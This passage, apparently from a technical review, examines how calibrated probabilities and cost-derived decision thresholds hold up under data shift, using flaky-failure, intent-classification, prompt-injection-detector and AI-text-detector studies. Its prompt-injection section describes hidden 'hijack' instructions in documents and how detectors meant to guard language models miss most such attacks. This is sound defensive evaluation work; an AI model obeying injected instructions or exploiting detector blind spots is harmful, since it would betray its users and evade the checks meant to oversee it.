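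The same loss of calibration can also raise the total cost of errors much more for one operator than for another. Bench added random noise to the pulse signals that a wearable device uses to detect atrial fibrillation. Among 15,377 recordings, false alarms at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 409 to 3,746, while missed cases fell from 3,464 to 2,867. With error costs that give a threshold of 0.381, the noise raises the total cost by 39 percent. With costs that give a threshold of 0.218, where missed cases matter more, the increase is only 9 percent, although the change in ECE is the same.

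Excess cost as defined here includes only what better use of the score could save. In the earlier example, where two workloads shared a calibrated probability of 0.20, the excess cost was zero, but rerunning the analytics failures still wasted an expected 0.35 per run, averaged over both workloads. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the underlying problem grouping loss, and derive upper and lower bounds on its cost from the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score. For this example, the bounds are 0 and 0.42. In their hate-speech tests, elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, but methods that used the text as well as the score did.

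### Measures built for decisions

**Net benefit** expresses the value of a rule in units of true positives. Medical researchers have used it since 2006. For a rule that acts on some of n cases,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × τ*/(1 − τ*)

The factor τ*/(1 − τ*) is the number of true positives that one false positive cancels out. At a threshold of 0.128 it is 0.147, so about seven wasted reruns cancel out one flaky failure caught. Net benefit is 0.059 for Model 1, 0.024 for Model 2, 0.037 for rerunning everything, and 0 for escalating everything. On the same cases, net benefit always ranks rules in the same order as total cost, and calculating it requires only the cost ratio, not the individual costs.

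A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and one for each constant policy. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) describe a model as clinically harmful if its line falls below that of the better constant policy at any threshold. The curve is most useful when users have different costs. An operator with one threshold needs only the point at that threshold, where a model can fail even if it does well over most of the curve.

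Net benefit has limits as a measure of transfer. A perfect rule has a net benefit equal to the share of positives, so the same value can be excellent at one site and poor at another. Net benefit also describes only the data on which the operator computed it. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues address this second limit by averaging net benefit over base rates between a lower and an upper bound that the user supplies, with equal weight for equal steps in log-odds. The average summarizes how a model would perform under a range of label shifts, but it assumes that the change in the data is a label shift and that the operator corrects the probabilities for the new base rate.

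**Threshold calibration** concerns whether an operator can predict the cost of a decision rule before using it. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues study forecasts of a number, such as the days a patient will stay in hospital, where the hospital acts if the forecast probability of a short stay is high enough. A forecaster is threshold-calibrated if its forecasts are right on average among the cases on each side of every such cut-off. The researchers prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the predicted cost of every threshold rule to equal its true cost. In tests on hospital stays and protein data, their method brought predicted and true costs closer together, while true costs stayed about the same or fell slightly.

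A team can forecast its costs accurately and still make bad decisions. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a forecaster that gives every case the same overall distribution meets their condition and is nearly useless. A version of the condition for flaky failures at one threshold would require the average prediction to match the true share among the escalated runs and, separately, among the rerun ones. Suppose half the escalated runs have a prediction of 0.05 and a true share of 0.15, and the other half have a prediction of 0.11 and a true share of 0.01. Both averages are 0.08, so the team forecasts its costs correctly, but it should have rerun the failures in the second half.

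**Adjusted thresholds** are meant for an operator who knows roughly how large the calibration error is but not its direction. Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold that minimizes the worst possible loss. If every probability may be off by up to α, then for a case with prediction v, acting does most harm when the true risk is v − α, and not acting does most harm when it is v + α. These two losses are proportional to τ* − v + α and v + α − τ*. They are equal at v = τ*, so the threshold should stay at τ*. The answer changes only near the ends of the scale. If v is below α, for example, the lowest possible true risk is 0, not v − α. The largest loss from acting is then proportional to τ*, and the two losses are equal at v = 2τ* − α.

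The threshold therefore falls to 2τ* − α when τ* is between α/2 and α, and to zero when τ* is below α/2. High thresholds rise in the same way. If the limit α applies to the ECE instead of to each probability, a low threshold falls further, to the higher of 1 + α − α/τ* and the lowest possible prediction. For flaky failures, where the threshold is 0.128, an α of 0.14 would lower it to 0.116 if the limit applies to each probability and to 0.044 if it applies to the ECE. With an α of 0.12, the threshold would stay at 0.128 in both cases.

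Rothblum and Yona tested the method on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23 percent of whom died within six months. Their model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. For that group, the model was worse than a constant policy at some thresholds, and an adjustment with α = 0.2 removed the harm. But when they had plenty of training data, using a large α removed much of the model's benefit. The method depends on a good guess at α in the target, and someone with enough target labels to make that guess can usually see the direction of the error and correct it.

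**Calibration decision loss** is how much users lose by trusting the probabilities as they are. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it both for one fixed decision problem and as the worst case over all problems with bounded payoffs. For two actions and one cost ratio, the fixed version is the excess cost derived above, apart from the units. The worst-case version suits a developer who supplies probabilities to users with unknown costs. It is at least a constant times the square of the ECE and at most a constant times the ECE, so a low ECE limits every user's loss.

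*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample is enough to estimate the worst-case loss if the comparison allows every possible remapping of the probabilities. Estimation becomes feasible if the comparison allows only maps that never decrease as the probability rises. The paper also proves that isotonic regression, given enough data, does almost as well as the best such map for every bounded decision problem at once. One isotonic calibrator can therefore serve users with many different thresholds. The guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution, but not from a shifted one.

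When calibrators are restricted to rising maps, an operator with one threshold can check whether recalibration might help by comparing, on labelled target cases, the cost at the current raw cut-off with the lowest cost at any raw cut-off. If the gap is large, a new calibrator could help. If the gap is small and the cost is still too high, the classifier is the problem. The best cut-off on a small sample looks better than it is, so the operator should confirm a large gap on fresh cases.

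### One threshold in the SCOUT study

SCOUT, the flaky-failure system of Zhu and colleagues, provides a test of one threshold by both cost and ECE. Its main benchmark comes from a simulator that ran 12,000 database tests with faults such as network delay, packet loss and disk noise, and reran each failure up to eight times. This produced the 3,680 failures mentioned earlier. The calibration tests use a logistic regression on measurements from the two minutes before each failure. The costs are the same as for the two invented models, and the threshold is 0.128 throughout.

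The temporal test trains on the earliest 60 percent of the failures, calibrates on the next 20 percent and tests on the last 20 percent (736 failures). The other three tests cover a move to new workloads, a change from database version 7 to version 8, and a change from version 8 to version 7.5. Neither choosing nor fitting the calibrator uses target labels. Each table cell gives the total cost and then the ECE. Because the costs are totals, they are comparable only within a column.

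| Calibrator | Later period | New workloads | Version 8 to 7.5 | Version 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 765.4 / 0.337 | 1,224.5 / 0.336 | 1,290.5 / 0.323 | 1,244.9 / 0.326 |
| Sigmoid | 538.4 / 0.006 | 869.5 / 0.025 | 930.6 / 0.007 | 1,153.9 / 0.041 |
| Beta | 524.7 / 0.016 | 839.3 / 0.024 | 930.5 / 0.023 | 995.9 / 0.038 |
| Isotonic | 496.9 / 0.017 | 870.5 / 0.035 | 998.8 / 0.066 | 875.5 / 0.033 |
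| Calibration tree | 532.5 / 0.025 | 1,004.5 / 0.062 | 1,091.4 / 0.073 | 934.9 / 0.045 |
| Venn-Abers | 501.5 / 0.019 | 867.4 / 0.029 | 1,012.8 / 0.056 | 867.9 / 0.018 |
| Bayesian binning (light version) | 556.7 / 0.034 | 941.0 / 0.033 | 985.9 / 0.034 | 899.9 / 0.027 |

The study also includes its own overlap-aware procedure, which chooses among such calibrators, and cluster-level temperature scaling, which barely improved on the raw scores.

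Every calibrator in the table is better than none by both cost and ECE, but the best calibrator often differs between the two measures. In the move from version 8 to 7.5, the sigmoid and beta calibration have nearly equal costs, 930.6 and 930.5, although their ECEs are 0.007 and 0.023. In the move from 7.5 to 8, the calibration tree has the highest ECE of any calibrator, 0.045, but its cost is 219 lower than that of the sigmoid, whose ECE is 0.041. On later data, the sigmoid has the lowest ECE, but its cost is 41.5 higher than that of isotonic regression.

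The last of these disagreements may be partly noise. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for typed decision models, compares each ECE with the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have by chance. It keeps the predictions fixed, draws new labels at random from the predicted probabilities and computes the ECE, repeating this 200 times. For 736 failures, about 11 percent of them positive, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.009 if all its predictions fell in one bin, and about 0.016 if they were spread evenly over three. The figures of 0.006 and 0.017 are therefore weak evidence that the sigmoid is better calibrated than isotonic regression.

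Better ranking did not guarantee lower cost either. Zhu and colleagues measure ranking by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random ordering scores about the share of positives. In the temporal test, a spline model had the highest PR-AUC of eight models, 0.236, and a decision cost of 503.0 after isotonic regression. The logistic regression had a PR-AUC of 0.191 but a lower cost, 496.9. Isotonic regression was also not always better than the sigmoid on later data. For a small convolutional network, the cost was 558.9 with isotonic regression and 523.0 with the sigmoid.

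### Comparing SCOUT with no model at all

The paper compares calibrated scores with raw ones but not with the two constant policies. The paper's published costs are enough for the following check, which is not part of the study.

Rerunning all 736 failures in the temporal test would cost 110.4 in overhead, plus 1 for each persistent failure. Four quite different models have an uncalibrated cost of exactly 765.4, as does a method that reruns 100 percent of failures in another of the paper's experiments. If 765.4 is the cost of rerunning everything, 655 of the failures are persistent and 81 are flaky. The result for a doubled overhead fits these counts. Rerunning everything would then cost 875.8, and escalating one persistent failure while rerunning the rest would cost 874.5, which is the reported figure.

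A team could thus have done the same at this threshold without a model. Escalating everything would have had a lower decision cost, at 8 × 81 = 648. An ECE of 0.337 with 11 percent positives also suggests that the raw scores averaged about 0.45, as they would if the classifier had been trained on balanced classes. Much of the gain from calibration may therefore come from correcting a known offset, which is useful but provides little evidence of how well a calibrator works after the data shift.

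Isotonic regression lowers the cost by 268.5 compared with the uncalibrated result, but by only 151.1 compared with escalating everything. The latter saving is still worthwhile, at 23 percent, or 0.205 per failure. By the earlier ceiling, an ECE of 0.023 could eliminate it in the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues then repeat the temporal test with different costs. The threshold changes with the costs, so the test shows how the system would perform for a team with other costs. They call this a test of cost misspecification, but testing what happens when a team gets its costs wrong would require keeping the threshold at 0.128 and changing only the costs used to score the result. The last two columns come from the counts of 655 and 81.

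| Change in costs | τ* | Uncalibrated | Sigmoid | Isotonic | Rerun everything | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 765.4 | 538.4 | 496.9 | 765.4 | 648.0 |
| c_fn halved | 0.230 | 698.4 | 324.0 | 305.9 | 765.4 | 324.0 |
| c_fn doubled | 0.068 | 765.4 | 770.9 | 757.1 | 765.4 | 1,296.0 |
| c_auto doubled | 0.144 | 874.5 | 533.5 | 537.1 | 875.8 | 648.0 |

When c_fn is halved, the sigmoid appears to save more than half the cost of using the raw scores, but it costs exactly as much as escalating everything. When c_fn is doubled, the sigmoid costs 5.5 more than rerunning everything, and isotonic regression saves only 8.3, or about 1 percent. The study concludes that the benefit of calibration is robust to moderate errors in the costs, but compared with a team that has no model, the benefit is large in only two of the four rows.

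A model can help most when τ* is close to the share of positives, because neither constant policy is then clearly right. Here the share is 0.110. At a threshold of 0.230, few failures are likely enough to be flaky to justify a rerun, and at 0.068, few are unlikely enough to be flaky to justify escalation. A saving measured at one cost ratio may therefore not carry over to another.

The paper does not report how many test failures were flaky in the three transfers, so only a rough comparison is possible. If the share was 12.55 percent, as in the whole benchmark, and the raw scores again led to rerunning nearly everything, the better constant policy would cost about 1,200 for the new workloads, 1,220 for the move to version 8 and 1,265 for the move to version 7.5. Most calibrators would beat it comfortably. The exception is the sigmoid in the move to version 8, whose cost of 1,153.9 would be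 only about 5 percent lower, and would be higher than the cost of escalating everything if the flaky share was below 11.9 percent.

### The GitHub Actions trace

The study's largest real dataset comes from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated software tests. Zhu and colleagues collected 157,807 runs from 36 public projects and grouped them into 36,241 failures. A failure counts as flaky if any of up to three later runs of the same code succeeded within 24 hours. No later run existed for 89 percent of the failures, which left 3,953 with a label. The classifier used only information such as the time, the type of event and the project's earlier results.

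| Calibrator | ECE | Cost | Cost reweighted for missing labels | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 728.80 | 706.43 | 60.4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.039 | 606.90 | 546.60 | 51.0 |
| Beta | 0.039 | 589.45 | 541.17 | 62.5 |
| Calibration tree | 0.042 | 608.05 | 547.28 | 50.5 |
| Isotonic | 0.030 | 608.05 | 547.28 | 50.5 |

Calibration lowers the cost by 17 to 19 percent, so the main result of the simulation holds on real failures. The best calibrator again depends on the measure. Isotonic regression has the lowest ECE, but it ties with the calibration tree for the highest cost among the calibrators. The raw scores do better than every calibrator except beta on the paper's rough estimate of hours saved.

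This trace is weaker evidence for carrying a threshold to a new domain. The table reports no transfer between projects, and the labelled failures are those that someone chose to rerun, which are probably more often flaky than the rest. The reweighted cost is meant to correct for this selection, but it does so only as far as the recorded information explains who reran what. The constant policies are missing here too. If the test set was a fifth of the labelled failures and the costs were the same as before, rerunning everything would have had a lower decision cost than beta calibration whenever more than about 40 percent of those failures were flaky.

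The study also caused 341 failures on real installations of TiDB, a distributed database, and 194 of them were flaky. For transfers between TiDB versions, it reports only ranking quality. In cross-validation, the logistic regression had a PR-AUC of 0.623, compared with about 0.57 for a random ordering. The simulated transfers are therefore the study's only direct evidence of how using the same threshold on another workload or version affects decision cost.

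### A protocol for testing a threshold

The operator should fix the costs, the threshold and the list of candidate calibrators before looking at any test labels. One test should use the time-ordered split described earlier, and others should each leave one whole domain, such as a site or a software version, out of both training and calibration. If the system will meet new domains, the best test uses more recent data from an unseen domain. The operator should report results separately for each domain, since a large saving at one site can hide a loss at another.

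The threshold should be compared with two constant policies. For n test cases with a share π of positives, acting on every case costs n × (c_auto + (1 − π) × c_fp), and acting on none costs n × π × c_fn. The threshold should cost less than the cheaper of the two. Earlier data should determine which constant policy to use, because an operator would not know the new π in advance, but reporting both costs lets readers judge for themselves.

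**Intervals on cost differences.** A total cost can depend on a few high-cost errors. In the temporal SCOUT test, the costs of isotonic regression and the sigmoid differ by 41.5, about the saving from catching five flaky failures at 7.85 each. The paper gives no intervals for these costs, but their width can be roughly estimated. In one set of counts that reproduces both totals exactly, the sigmoid reruns 116 failures, 27 of them flaky, and isotonic regression reruns the same 116 plus 50 more, with 11 of those 50 flaky.

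With these counts, the 95 percent interval for isotonic regression's saving is 53 to 249 compared with escalating everything, and −11 to 94 compared with the sigmoid. The test would show that isotonic regression is better than no model, but not that it is better than the sigmoid. A rule that saved half as much per failure would need roughly 1,200 test cases before its interval excluded zero.

The confidence interval should be for the difference in cost between two rules on the same cases, because the rules usually agree on most cases and the shared costs cancel out. To compute it with the bootstrap, the operator draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, recomputes the difference, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. If failures come in groups, for example from one storage outage, the operator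 should draw whole groups, or the interval will be too narrow. To include uncertainty about where the raw cut-off should be, the operator can also refit the calibrator on resampled calibration data.

**Observed frequency near the threshold.** The operator should report the share of positives among the cases just above the raw cut-off and among those just below it, with the number of cases in each group. Suppose 12 of the 150 failures just above the cut-off are flaky. Their share is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.022. This is more than two standard errors below the threshold of 0.128, so the cut-off is probably too low. Rerunning these 150 failures wasted about 65, according to the excess-cost formula. If 17 had been flaky, the share would be 0.113, and the operator could not tell which side of the threshold the true frequency is on. The estimated waste would then be about 20.

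The results should still include the ECE, next to the value expected by chance, because it can reveal errors that would matter if the costs changed. An operator who has labels for only a few hundred target cases should use them to compare costs and to check the cases near the cut-off.

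## What happened when thresholds were carried to new domains

Few published tests of thresholds on new data follow this protocol. The SCOUT study applied a threshold derived from costs to simulated software builds, but most researchers have tested other kinds. Some tuned the threshold on validation data, and others chose it to meet a target, such as 95 percent accuracy or 1 percent false alarms. As the storage fix showed, a threshold can miss such a target even when the probabilities are right.

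The AUROC and the error rates within each class help to find the cause of a failure. A lower AUROC means the classifier separates the classes less well, and no new cut-off can change that. If the AUROC holds but the same raw cut-off misses a different share of the positives or flags a different share of the negatives, the scores have shifted, and a new cut-off may help. A change in class frequency alone does not affect the AUROC or these error rates.

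### Typed decision models and Jev

Several of these tests use typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller supplies as text with each request. The options might be descriptions of three departments that could handle a customer's message. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, has a fixed list of classes. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes three types of question: a choice among named options, a yes-or-no question, and a score on an ordered scale.

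Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe, introduced this interface. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev opened to early users on 15 September 2026, and TypeSafe trains it with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has not published the architecture or the training data. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which limits later calibration. In Brom and Weigang's tests, about three quarters of Jev's answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, and temperature scaling cannot change those. Laya, a model with the same interface, has open weights, so anyone can retrain it.

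Jev was trained for calibration but was not calibrated on every task. Rafe and Das measured an ECE of 0.033 on simulated business workflows and 0.032 on requests with 150 possible intents, but 0.251 on four social-science tasks, such as judging how polite a request is. These figures, like the others for typed decision models below, concern the probability of the most likely option. Fitting one temperature per task on separate labelled cases cut the social-science ECE to 0.038, but the answers were still not good enough to automate. Jev was right in only 50 to 66 percent of the social-science cases, and no threshold on its original probabilities let software accept more than a negligible share of them with an error rate of 5 percent or less.

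A calibrator can also make calibration worse when the number of options changes. Kev-9B, an open model, has a stored temperature of 2.30 that its developer fitted on questions with few options. On the 150-intent task, Rafe and Das found an ECE of 0.377 with this temperature and 0.051 without it.

Brom and Weigang tested cost-derived thresholds on data similar to the calibration data, which gives a baseline for the transfers to new domains. Models identified the intent of Portuguese voice-assistant requests, and software either accepted each answer or sent it to a person for review. If accepting a wrong answer costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. At this threshold, Jev's decisions cost the equivalent of 0.248 reviews per request. Tuning the threshold to minimize cost on the calibration data reduced this only slightly, to 0.234. Laya's cost was 0.99 with its original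 probabilities and 0.79 after temperature scaling.

Sending every request to a person costs 1.00, so Laya without calibration saved almost nothing. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, where the threshold is 0.99, Laya cost 3.04 before temperature scaling and 1.28 after it, both more than reviewing everything. Tuning was risky at this ratio because the threshold depended on a few errors. For a version of Laya retrained on Portuguese requests, the tuned threshold cost 0.90 per request on new cases, compared with 0.59 for the threshold derived from the cost ratio.

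### Promising an accuracy

Some operators would rather promise a level of accuracy than state costs, for example that at least 95 percent of the answers accepted without review will be right. The obvious way to choose a threshold for this is to try values on labelled calibration cases, from the lowest up, and keep the first at which at least 95 percent of the accepted answers are right.

This method fails about half the time even when the data don't change. It picks the threshold where the calibration sample only just meets the target, and the true accuracy there is about as likely to be below 95 percent as above it. Brom and Weigang measured this by treating 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population and drawing thousands of calibration samples from them. Wherever the target was high enough to matter, the chosen threshold fell short of it in 39 to 53 percent of the samples. In 147 of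 their 190 tests of this kind, on various models and datasets, the method failed in more than 5 percent of samples.

**Learn then Test**, a procedure from Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires statistical evidence before it accepts a threshold. It works as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, the operator fixes the target accuracy α, the acceptable chance δ of choosing a threshold that misses the target, and a list of candidate thresholds.
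2. For each candidate, the operator counts the calibration cases it accepts, n, and the number of those that are right, c.
3. The operator computes p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ c), the chance of at least c right answers if the true accuracy were exactly α. A small p is evidence that the true accuracy is higher.
4. The operator starts with the highest threshold, skips any that accept too few cases to pass, and moves down the list for as long as p is at most δ. The last threshold to pass before the first failure is the one to use. If none passes, every case goes to a person.

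The guarantee depends on the fixed order. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true accuracy is below α only if the highest testable threshold of that kind passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Rafe and Das use a version without a fixed order. They test 50 candidates at level δ/50 each and take the lowest threshold that passes.

Even if every accepted answer is right, it takes a minimum number of accepted cases to support a promise about accuracy. With n right answers and no errors, p = αⁿ, which is at most δ only if n is at least ln δ / ln α. With δ = 0.05, a promise of 95 percent accuracy requires 59 accepted cases, and a promise of 99 percent requires 299. Brom and Weigang give 58 and 298 for a similar Bayesian rule, which in effect starts with one imaginary right answer. Rafe and Das's version, with δ = 0.10, requires 122 cases without an error for a 95 percent promise.

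To support a claim of at least 95 percent accuracy, at most 4 of 200 accepted cases can be wrong, or 38 of 1,000. The observed accuracy must therefore be at least 98 percent in the smaller sample and 96.2 percent in the larger one.

*ThinkJev* (2026) applied the procedure to typed decisions made by several Qwen language models. With an error limit of 5 percent, the procedure accepted 24.5 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's test decisions, and 3.9 percent of those were wrong. With a limit of 1 percent, it accepted none, because passing would have required about 300 accepted groups of decisions without an error. With a limit of 10 percent, Qwen3.8-27B had an error rate of 10.5 percent (interval 9.5 to 11.7), but the guarantee allows for occasional failures of this kind.

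The binomial calculation assumes that the calibration cases and the future cases come from the same population. In Brom and Weigang's 190 tests under that condition, Learn then Test's failure rate never exceeded 5 percent. They then checked six of the thresholds on about 3,000 further requests per language from the same collection. The retrained Laya was 97.5 percent accurate on the original requests and 96.5 percent accurate on the new ones. That one-point drop was enough to make a 99 percent guarantee fail in 30 percent of the samples. The procedure allows for sampling error but not for shift, and its margin for sampling error shrinks as the calibration set grows.

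### Other languages and typing errors

Brom and Weigang also carried a threshold with a 95 percent promise from English to other languages. They used MASSIVE, which contains the same voice-assistant requests in 52 locales, so the language changes while the tasks and options stay the same. They set Jev's threshold on 1,000 American English requests and applied it to 1,000 different requests in each of the other 51 locales.

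The guarantee held in 8 of the 51 locales. In the other 43, between 31 and 100 percent of the calibration samples gave a threshold that missed the target. The guarantee held in the same number of locales with Learn then Test as with the simple method. Yet Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was low in all 51 locales, between 0.009 and 0.030.

The margin above the target in English explains this result. In English, the threshold accepted more than 99 percent of the requests, and 96.2 percent of the accepted answers were right, 1.2 points above the target. The accepted answers met the target in every locale where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and missed it in every locale where accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower. The largest drop in accuracy from English was 9.4 points.

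The low ECE means that Jev's average probability fell along with its accuracy, because the gap between the two cannot exceed the ECE. A threshold low enough to accept nearly all English requests filters out few of the harder ones in Welsh or Khmer, even if their probabilities are right. A cost-derived threshold of 0.90 would instead send more requests to a person in the languages where more probabilities fall below 0.90. The accuracy of accepted answers could still drop, even if every decision were right on cost grounds. Brom and Weigang did not measure decision costs by language, and an ECE of 0.03 leaves room for errors in probabilities near 0.90. But their result is evidence against promising the same accuracy in a new language, not against reusing a cost-derived threshold there.

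Calibrating separately in each language only partly helped Laya. For the version retrained on Portuguese, the promise held in 9 of 51 locales with the simple method and in 20 with Learn then Test. For the original version, it held in 3 locales with the simple method and in 35 with Learn then Test, but under Learn then Test that version typically accepted only 45 of every 1,000 requests. These counts are rough because each locale had only one fixed test set of 1,000.

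Typing errors had a similar effect. In one test, Brom and Weigang put typos in 10 percent of the words, swapped some neighbouring words, and removed accents, capitals and punctuation. They kept the thresholds from clean text. The failure rates below are for their Bayesian rule.

| Model and language | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy on noisy text | Samples in which the 95% promise failed on noisy text |
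|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 75% |
| Retrained Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Retrained Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 97% |

On clean text, the failure rate was zero in all four rows. The promise failed too often in 9 of 12 combinations of noise and language for Jev and in 11 of 12 for the retrained Laya, and Learn then Test gave the same result.

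A higher threshold offers little protection against the worst typos. Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and in 27.5 percent of them the typo changed the retrained Laya's decision. The median probability of those decisions had been 0.9999 before the typo. Retraining the model on text with typing errors recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise in Portuguese, with no loss on clean text. A calibrator could not have produced this gain, because it came from a better classifier.

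### Prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is an instruction that diverts a language model from its task, hidden in text the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Developers often place a detector in front of the model to estimate the probability that each input is an attack.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors and a language model prompted to act as a judge. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless stand-alone prompts, then kept it fixed. The hardest test hid "hijack" instructions in documents, for example an order to reply only in emoji. It had 150 attacks and 778 harmless documents. The last column shows the result of resetting the threshold to flag 1 percent of the harmless documents instead.

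| Detector | Attacks missed, original data | Attacks missed, hijack test | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC, hijack test | Attacks missed after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.42 | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.62 | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.91 | not reported |

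The three released detectors had lost most of their ability to separate attacks from harmless documents, and ProtectAI-v2 did worse than chance. Resetting the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless documents made the detectors miss more attacks, because they had been flagging far more than that. A new calibrator that preserves the order of the scores would not improve the separation.

Biswas attributes the judge's failure purely to calibration because the judge still ranked well. That is probably too optimistic for an operator who allows only 1 percent false alarms. If the scores of attacks and harmless documents followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.909 would mean catching about 33 percent of attacks at that rate, compared with 19.5 percent at the frozen threshold. Under the same assumptions, an operator who allowed 10 percent false alarms would catch about 73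 percent.

The case for moving the cut-off is clearer for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The larger Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.993 and missed only 1 percent of jailbreaks, but it flagged 16.6 percent of the harmless prompts. Because it separates the two groups so well, a higher cut-off should remove many of these false alarms while missing few additional jailbreaks.

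Biswas also warns that an ordinary ECE can hide missed attacks. In the test with scams or misinformation hidden in documents, the larger Prompt Guard had an ECE of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. The warning is sound, and the second figure means that most attacks got low probabilities, but it isn't evidence of miscalibration. Attacks made up 7 percent of this test, so a detector that gave every document a probability of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated and still have an ECE of 0.93 on the attacks alone. Checking whether the low probabilities were wrong would require counting the attacks among all the documents with similar scores.

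Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, ran a larger test on 47,611 held-out inputs, comparing Jev with the two Prompt Guard detectors and a GPT-5.5 judge. They fitted temperatures for the Prompt Guards on 2,000 separate cases and left Jev's probabilities unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
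| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 64.9% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M, scaled | 0.757 | 0.571 | 93.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M, scaled | 0.714 | 0.607 | 90.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 judge, scaled | 0.897 | 0.269 | 17.1% | 8.4% |

Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the larger Prompt Guard from 0.821 to 0.571 but, as it always does, left every decision at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged.

Class frequency may account for much of the remaining error. Attacks made up 88.2 percent of the test inputs, far more than in ordinary traffic. Lan and colleagues do not give the share of attacks among the 2,000 calibration cases. If half were attacks, the odds of an attack would be about 7.5 times higher in the test set, and a predicted probability of 0.50 should become 0.88. Adjusting the intercept to correct for this would lower the ECE but would not improve the ranking, so any cut-off that kept false alarms low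 would still catch few attacks (last column).

Lan and colleagues then let each detector pass its uncertain inputs to a reviewer, the GPT-5.5 judge with a threshold set to miss as few attacks as possible. They increased the share of inputs under review until the whole system missed no more than 1 percent of attacks. This required reviewing 91.9 percent of all inputs for the larger Prompt Guard, 92.5 percent for the smaller one and 92.6 percent for Jev. These figures describe the test set, since they were found using its labels and not with a threshold chosen in advance.

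Confident errors help explain why the shares are so high. The larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 0.011 before scaling, so they looked safe and came late in the queue for review. The reviewer also caused many false alarms. It had flagged 98.6 percent of harmless inputs in its own calibration data, and the combined systems blocked between 41 and 46 percent of harmless inputs at the crossing points.

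Lan and colleagues use illustrative penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. At the crossing points, the systems' average penalty was between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking every input would have reduced it to 0.12, because only 11.8 percent of the inputs were harmless. Most inputs in ordinary traffic are harmless, and an assistant that blocked everything would be useless there, so neither the penalties nor the ECE from this test reflects what an operator would see in use.

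### Detectors of AI-written text

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tested detectors trained on answers written by people and by ChatGPT. Each detector had one threshold, tuned for balanced accuracy on validation data and then frozen. Two standard detectors, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, had balanced accuracies of 98.3 and 99.5 percent on new answers of the same kind. But both failed on texts from other domains, and the texts they failed on differed.

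| Source of the texts | BERT: human texts recognised | BERT: AI texts caught | RoBERTa: human texts recognised | RoBERTa: AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 90.1% | 84.7% | 48.4% | 89.3% |
| Reddit | 99.1% | 72.4% | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| arXiv papers | 58.5% | 80.2% | 100.0% | 84.6% |
| Peer reviews | 100.0% | 49.8% | 99.3% | 79.3% |

Class frequency cannot explain these differences, since each percentage covers only one class, so the scores must have changed. For peer reviews, BERT's cut-off was probably too high. It classified all the human texts correctly but missed half of the AI texts, so a lower cut-off might have caught more AI texts with few false alarms. The paper gives no AUROC for single domains, so it is unclear how much this would have helped.

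Across all of M4, the collection in the table above, the paper's best detector had an AUROC of 0.944 and a balanced accuracy of 86.0 percent. Across all of a second, much larger collection, the figures were 0.815 and 71.9 percent. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, the highest balanced accuracy possible with these AUROCs would be about 87 and 74 percent. On this estimate, the frozen cut-off caused only one or two points of the loss in balanced accuracy, and weaker ranking caused the rest. Separate cut-offs for each domain might still recover more than a single new one.

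The harm from false flags depends on the class mix, even though balanced accuracy does not. In the larger collection, people wrote 74 percent of the texts, and the detector flagged 44 percent of those. Nearly six in ten flagged texts were therefore by people, so most accusations would be false if a university treated each flag as one.

A new text generator can also shift the scores. With the same threshold, the best detector caught 99.6 percent of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 82.7 percent of those in a harder set by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

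### Chest X-rays from another hospital system

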